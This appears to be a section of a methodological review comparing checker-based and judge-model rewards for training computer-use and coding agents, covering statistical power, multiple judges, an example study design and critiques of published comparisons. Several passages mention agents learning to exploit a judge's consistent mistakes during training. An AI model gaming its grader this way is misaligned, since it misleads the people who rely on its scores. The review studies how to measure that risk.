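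*Why2Speak* (2026) is closest to the present question because it compared two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning. It measured how much a model's actions depend on its reasoning. The three runs with the accuracy reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the runs with the faithfulness reward scored between +0.063 and +0.110. A comparison of one run from each arm could therefore have favored either reward.

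Verma (2026), in *What Broke &amp; Why*, a practitioner's book on small training runs, gives a formula for the number of seeds per arm:

$$S = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs. With a $\sigma$ of five points, which Verma uses, a three-point gap needs 44 runs per arm. With a $\sigma$ of one point, the formula gives two runs for a three-point gap, four for two points and 16 for one point. The small numbers are too optimistic, because two or three runs give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. With three runs per arm, an ordinary t-test has 80% power only for gaps of about three times $\sigma$. Welch's version of the test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) prefers, doesn't assume that both arms vary equally. That seems wise here, given how different the two arms in *PRIOR* were.

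Results may well vary more between runs with judged rewards than with programmatic checkers, because an agent sometimes learns to exploit its judge and training collapses. If four runs reach 50% and a fifth collapses to 30%, the standard deviation is nine points. A team with one run per arm would probably miss the collapse, but its only run could also be the one that collapsed.

The table combines all this for two agents that each have a success rate of 45%. It assumes that they disagree on 20% of tasks, that luck accounts for 13 of those 20 points, and that $\sigma$ is one point.

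| Test tasks | Training runs per arm | Attempts per task and run | Paired | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 1 | 1 | no | 12.4 points |
| 280 | 1 | 1 | yes | 8.5 points |
| 280 | 1 | 4 | yes | 6.7 points |
| 280 | 5 | 1 | yes | 5.5 points |
| 1,120 | 1 | 1 | yes | 5.4 points |
| 1,120 | 5 | 1 | yes | 3.1 points |

Most published gaps between checkers and judges are smaller than any number in the last column. Those studies could have detected large effects, but their near-ties are weak evidence that the rewards are equally good.

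### 7. More than one judge, tuned equally

"Judged reward" covers any judge model with any prompt, so a result from one judge may not hold for others. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues observed that papers on training with rubrics (lists of grading criteria) consistently treat the judge as a fixed implementation detail and usually use a single model.

One study trained the same small model with five judges, using the same rubrics each time. Scores on medical questions ranged from 29.6% to 33.9%, up from 25.7% before training. The best and worst judges therefore differed by 4.3 points, about as much as the model gained from training with the worst judge. The standard deviation across the five judges was about 1.9 points, roughly twice what we'd expect from changing only the random seed. Each medical score apparently comes from one training run, so some of the spread is training noise.

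A judge that works well for one kind of task may do badly on another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was nearly tied for the best judge on the medical questions but was the worst of the five on the science questions, where scores were averaged over five training seeds. A study using only this judge would have made judged rewards look good in medicine and poor in science.

The judges also differ in how they score answers that violate the rubric. One rubric required answers to say that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. An answer that justified overriding the refusal got 4.99 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from a newer DeepSeek model.

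A controlled comparison needs at least two judges from different model families, and preferably more. Two can show whether a conclusion depends on the judge, but not how much judges vary in general.

Equal tuning means trying the same number of configurations for every arm, on the same validation tasks. Tuning can change a result more than the reward does. When Liu and colleagues varied the disagreement threshold for one pair of judges, the medical score ranged from 25.1% to 33.0%, and only one of the four thresholds beat using none. Trying more configurations also raises the best score by luck. If each configuration's score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 equally good configurations will look about 1.9 points better than it is. If the team chose it on the test tasks, the reported score will include that error.

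Researchers should put as much effort into the checker as into the judge. Without small additions like the penalties in Xu and colleagues' search experiment, a comparison may treat a weak checker as representative of all programmatic rewards.

### An example design

Suppose a team has 3,000 tasks in office apps, all with checkers that read the saved files. It splits them by template into 800 for building and tuning the judges, 1,000 for training the agents and 1,200 for the test. Five arms start from the same model, with the same prompts, step limit and penalties:

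| Arm | Reward | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Pass or fail from the checker | The reference for the other arms |
| Judge A | Pass or fail from a prompted general model | How much success a ready-made judge gives up |
| Judge B | Pass or fail from a model of another family, trained on the 800 judge tasks | Whether the result depends on the judge |
| Hybrid | The average of the checker and Judge A | Whether a judge adds anything to a checker |
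| Checker with errors | The checker's result, flipped at random at Judge A's error rates | Whether Judge A's mistakes do more harm than random ones |

If Judge A passes 15% of failures and rejects 20% of successes on the judge tasks, the code in the error arm makes random errors at the same rates. Among groups of eight failures, 73% then contain at least one false pass, but these passes reward no particular behavior, so their effects partly cancel over many tasks. By contrast, a judge that always overlooks unsaved files rewards the same mistake every time.

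If the Judge A agent does about as well as the error-arm agent, Judge A's error rates are enough to explain the gap between it and the checker. If the Judge A agent does worse, it has probably learned to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes. If it does better, Judge A's mistakes may fall evenly within groups, where they cancel out, or the failures that Judge A passes may be the better attempts.

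Each arm gets five training runs of 20,000 rollouts. The team records hours, dollars and informative groups, and tests each agent at several points during training so that others can compare the arms at equal amounts of any of the three. It trains the judged arms beyond 20,000 rollouts if they need more to match the checker arm's totals. Before training, it writes down its main comparison, such as the checker against the average of the two judges. It calculates uncertainty by resampling both tasks and training runs.

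Under the earlier assumptions, this design can detect a gap of about 3.1 points between two arms. If the team tests the checker against each of the other four arms, it should correct for the number of tests, which raises the detectable gap to about 3.7 points.

People then grade rollouts on 200 of the test tasks for each arm, all from one randomly chosen training run, without knowing which arm produced which rollout. That sample is too small to measure a three-point gap directly, but it's large enough to reveal a large bias in the scripts, such as accepting 95% of one arm's successes and 80% of another's. If such a bias appears, people should grade the rest of the test tasks.

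At the invented prices from the budget example, with graders at $40 an hour, the study costs about $145,000:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 25 training runs at $4,000 | $100,000 |
| Judging in three arms | $15,000 |
| 3,000 checkers | $15,000 |
| Two graders for each of 1,000 rollouts (200 hours) | $8,000 |
| 30,000 test rollouts | $6,000 |
| Training Judge B | $1,000 |

Running one training seed per arm would save about $97,000 but raise the smallest detectable gap from 3.1 to 5.4 points. A team with less money would do better to drop the hybrid and error arms than to reduce the number of seeds.

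Even if it succeeds, this study would provide no direct evidence about tasks that have no checker. Code can easily test whether a file contains the right total, and a judge may also find that easy to see, but a judge may have much more trouble deciding whether a presentation is persuasive. The team could test how well a judge carries over to unfamiliar work by building Judge B on spreadsheet tasks only and using it to train agents on email tasks. But the comparison would still require checkers for the email tasks, so the study would not cover tasks for which nobody can write one.

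## Other published comparisons checked against the same requirements

The example design takes a lot of resources, and published studies meet only some of its requirements, as four more papers show. Three of them train agents. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares scripts with a judge on the same desktop tasks. Wu and colleagues add a judge's ranking to unit tests for software agents. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a desktop agent with several different judges. The fourth paper, *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a judge agrees with checkers but trains no agent.

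Three of these four papers came from a list of leads and the fourth from a search by title, with no systematic search of the literature. The sample leaves out at least three other works on judging or training computer-use agents (*OS-Themis*, *CUA-Gym* and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*), and probably more.

### Scripts and a judge on the same desktop tasks

Shi and colleagues ran the comparison that was missing from VeriCUA. They trained one agent on OSWorld tasks with rewards from the tasks' scripts, a second on the same tasks with rewards from a judge, and a third with the judge's rewards on generated tasks that have no scripts.

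The judge works in the environment as the agent left it. It lists the conditions the finished task should satisfy, then checks each one with shell commands, file readers or clicks in the app. It treats any condition it can't verify as unmet, and the reward is the share of conditions met. Like VeriCUA's Probe, the judge can find evidence that the screenshots don't show, such as an image file the agent was asked to export to the desktop.

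| Training tasks | Reward | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Scripts | 34.9% |
| OSWorld | Judge | 34.0% |
| Generated | Judge | 33.5% |

The scripts lead the judge by 0.9 points, or about three tasks. The paper doesn't give the number of training runs. If there was one run per arm and one attempt per task, the noise assumptions from the example design give a 95% interval from 4.5 points in the judge's favor to 6.3 points in the scripts' favor.

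Shi and colleagues conclude that their judge's training signal can be comparable to that of the scripts. Testing this requires the starting agent's score, which they don't report. If the agent started at 20%, the judge produced 94% of the scripts' gain (14.0 points out of 14.9). If it started at 33%, the judge produced about half (1.0 out of 1.9), and the agent improved little with either reward.

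The form of the reward may also have differed between the arms, as it did in GUI-Genesis. Suppose eight rollouts all fail, but two meet two of three conditions and the other six meet one. A pass/fail script gives no signal. If the judge's reward is the share of conditions met, GRPO gives the two better rollouts advantages of +1.73 and the others −0.58. When the team measured the judge's accuracy, it counted only rewards above 0.8 as successes. If training used the same cutoff, the judge would give no signal here either, but it is unclear from the description of the training runs whether it did.

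The third arm looks like the most useful result for developers without scripts, but calling its tasks out-of-distribution, as the paper does, is generous. The team's generator groups existing tasks, some of them from OSWorld, by starting state (files, apps and settings), and a language model then writes new instructions for each group. The agent may therefore have practiced on the same spreadsheets and mail folders that appear in the test. The paper also doesn't describe any split of OSWorld into training and test tasks for the first two arms.

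The paper's strongest evidence for the judge's accuracy comes from a version that used GPT-5.5, but the judge in the training runs used the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with human reviewers on 94 of 100 generated tasks and passed none of the 71 failures. On the team's own benchmark of 321 recorded attempts, the Qwen judge passed 16 of 164 failures, and the GPT-5.5 judge passed 8 of 169.

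The two judges graded the same recorded attempts but had different numbers of failures to grade. The team ran the scripts after each judge had finished, and the scripts counted 171 successes when the judge had only looked at screenshots, but between 152 and 164 when it had worked in the environment. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to changes the judge made and partly to imperfect replays. A study that collects both a script's and a judge's verdict on the same rollout should therefore run the script first or give each grader its own copy of the final state.

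### Ranking attempts that have the same test result

Wu and colleagues ask a narrower question: if a software agent already gets rewards from unit tests, does it help to have a judge rank the attempts that the tests can't tell apart? Their judge is the model being trained. In the main version it ranks only failures:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times, and the tests mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.
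2. The same model reads the failed attempts in pairs. It sees the actions and their outputs, without the agent's private reasoning, and also the official fix for the bug.
3. For each pair, it picks the attempt that made more progress and calls its preference slight, clear or strong. For eight failures, it makes 20 of the 28 possible comparisons.
4. The trainer fits a score $s$ to each attempt so that the probability of attempt $i$ beating attempt $j$ is $1/(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$, with more weight on strong preferences.
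5. It converts the scores into bonuses between −0.15 and +0.15, with zero for attempts near the average. A failure's reward is its bonus, and a pass still earns 1.

A failed attempt can never earn a higher reward than a successful one, whatever score the judge gives it, so the design isolates the value of information about failures. SWE-RM's hybrid reward isolates it less cleanly because it adds both the judge's score and a penalty for unfinished attempts.

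The way the trainer computes advantages also limits the judge's influence. It subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts from each attempt's reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts fail, the best gets +0.15, the worst gets −0.15 and the rest get zero. The best attempt's advantage is +0.17, compared with +1.00 for a lone success in a group of eight. Under GRPO, the best attempt's advantage would be +2.00, compared with +2.65 for a lone success. Whether a small bonus has a small influence therefore depends on the training method.

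Each arm trained on the same 4,578 repair tasks. The table shows the average success rate over three test runs, first for the agent trained with tests alone, then for the one trained with tests and the ranking.

| Model | Training steps | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 270 | 31.0% → 33.2% | 7.1% → 8.7% | 7.1% → 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 400 | 32.1% → 34.7% | 6.3% → 8.1% | 6.7% → 8.2% |
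| Qwen3-32B | 270 | 34.4% → 35.5% | 7.7% → 8.6% | 4.9% → 5.6% |

Scores are higher with the ranking in all nine comparisons, but as with SWE-RM's hybrid, one lucky training run could raise an agent's scores on every benchmark. The two 14B rows may also be one pair of runs measured at two points. On Terminal-Bench, the gains are two, four and two successes out of 267 attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains are roughly the size of the standard error of the difference, which is about two points under the noise assumptions used above.

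The study's best feature is an arm that gets random bonuses from the same range. The agent in that arm solved 30.9% of SWE-bench Verified, against 31.0% with tests alone, so the gain probably doesn't come from merely breaking ties between failures.

Extra compute is also an unlikely explanation. Judging added about 20% to the training time, but the 14B agent with the ranking scored 33.2% after 270 steps, while the tests-only agent scored 32.1% after 400.

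Tuning is a bigger concern. The team compared five versions of the bonus on SWE-bench Verified, and the paper reports the one with the highest average there. The team had also tried scoring whole groups at once and grading each attempt against a rubric, but neither clearly helped. The gains on the other two benchmarks are more reassuring because the paper reports no tuning on them.

The judge also sees the official fix. Repair tasks built from past code changes usually come with one, but most other agent tasks don't. An arm in which the judge ranks attempts without seeing the fix would show whether the method could work on those tasks.

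### One desktop agent, several judges

Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on about 6,000 generated desktop tasks, with 16 rollouts per task, and changed only the judge. Their own judge first reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then looks up earlier screenshots if it needs more evidence, and operates the computer only if the screenshots don't settle the question. They don't describe an arm with a programmatic reward.

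The untrained agent solved 81 of the paper's 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks (22.4%). Training with the paper's own judge raised this to 124 tasks (34.3%), and training with the next best judge, from Dai and colleagues, raised it to 110 (30.5%). This gap of 14 tasks is more than four times the gap between scripts and judge in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. It would be significant in a paired test only if the two agents had different outcomes on about 51 tasks or fewer, and the paper mentions no repeated training runs.

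The results are also relevant to ZeroGUI's claim that a judge's false positives do more harm than its false negatives. Cui and colleagues tested each judge on the untrained agent's 361 attempts, which the scripts classified as 81 successes and 280 failures. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. WebRL is an earlier system for training web agents.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Total mistakes | Agent after training |
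|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | 34 | 43 | 90 | worse than with ZeroGUI's judge |
| ZeroGUI | 58 | 53 | 76 | no better than 30.5% |
| Dai and colleagues | 61 | 48 | 68 | 30.5% |
| Cui and colleagues | 70 | 43 | 54 | 34.3% |

WebRL's judge accepted fewer failures than ZeroGUI's but missed twice as many successes, and the agent trained with it was worse. In both this comparison and ZeroGUI's own experiment with three judges, the judges that made more total mistakes produced worse agents. Missed successes also seem to harm training when the agent succeeds in only about one attempt in five. However, the counts come from stored test attempts, and the judges' error rates may have been different on the training tasks.

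No arm trained on the scripts, so none could learn their quirks, and the scripts are a fair way to rank these agents. They are also strict. When Cui and colleagues reviewed a Claude agent's attempts, they found no false passes among the 202 that the scripts accepted, but two annotators agreed that the scripts had wrongly rejected 34 others. The scripts therefore accepted about 86% of that agent's successes.

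### How the three studies score

| Requirement | Shi and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | met (first two arms) | met | met |
| Same environment and starting model | not stated | met | met |
| Budgets matched and reported | not stated | met | met (rollouts) |
| No judge overlap | not stated | not met | not stated |
| Independent success measure | not met | not met | met |
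| Several seeds and a paired test | not stated | not met | not stated |
| More than one judge, equal tuning | not met | not met | not met |
| *Agent trained with a checker alone* | yes | yes | no |
| *Agent trained with a judge alone* | yes | no | yes |

The last two rows determine what we can learn from a study, though they aren't requirements. Only Shi and colleagues trained one agent with a checker alone and another with a judge alone, and their paper omits most of the details needed to assess the comparison.

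Wu and colleagues' comparison fails the judge-overlap requirement because they compared versions of the judge's bonus on SWE-bench Verified, their main test. They used unit tests for both training and final grading, but this should favor neither arm much, since both arms trained on test results. Their three test runs per agent don't count as training seeds.

Cui and colleagues matched the number of rollouts but not the compute used for judging, which can vary a lot. Shi and colleagues measured about 3,000 tokens for a Qwen verdict when the judge saw only two screenshots, and about 139,000 on average when it could work in the environment. Cui and colleagues compared at least seven judges, but they also fail the last requirement because they kept the older judges' original prompts while designing their own judge for this kind of task.

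### Why agreement with a checker doesn't settle the question

Many papers on judges report only how often the judge's verdicts match a checker's. These agreement studies take much less compute than training studies because they need only stored attempts.

Dai and colleagues built a judge that plans a follow-up task, which a second agent carries out on the phone. If the original task was to take two photos, the second agent opens the gallery and looks for them. Over more than 3,000 attempts on three phone benchmarks, the judge's verdicts matched the checkers' 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record. The team left training with this judge to future work, so its paper can't be marked against the seven requirements.

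A judge can agree closely with the checkers and still be useless for training. One of the agents in that study, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, succeeded in only 7.9% of its attempts. A judge that rejected every attempt would agree with the checkers 92.1% of the time, a higher rate than four of the eight older judge setups had on the same attempts. Used as a reward, it would give every rollout a zero, and the agent would learn nothing.

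Low agreement doesn't rule out a useful reward either. At regular points during training, Wu and colleagues compared their judge's choices with those of a larger model, Kimi K2.5, on 200 pairs of attempts. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, where random choices would score about 0.5. The agent trained with the judge's rankings still did better than the one trained on tests alone. In Meta's mathematics experiment, training with two judges whose accuracy differed by about ten points produced almost equally good models.

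Agreement does say a lot about a different use of judges, which is deciding when an agent should try again. Cui and colleagues derive a formula for an agent that makes $N$ attempts and submits one that the judge accepts, or a random one if the judge accepts none. If $p$ is the agent's success rate and $a$ is the judge's accuracy, the final success rate is

$$P = \frac{pa}{\alpha}\left(1 - \beta^N\right) + p(1-a)\beta^{N-1},$$

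where $\alpha = pa + (1-p)(1-a)$ is the chance that the judge accepts an attempt and $\beta = 1 - \alpha$. With a 30% success rate and five attempts, a judge that is 80% accurate raises success to 58%, and one that is 90% accurate raises it to 70%.

There is no such formula for training. The calculation above assumes that the agent stays the same and that the judge's mistakes are random, but an agent in training can learn to exploit the judge's consistent mistakes. The judge's agreement rate on the original attempts would not predict this.
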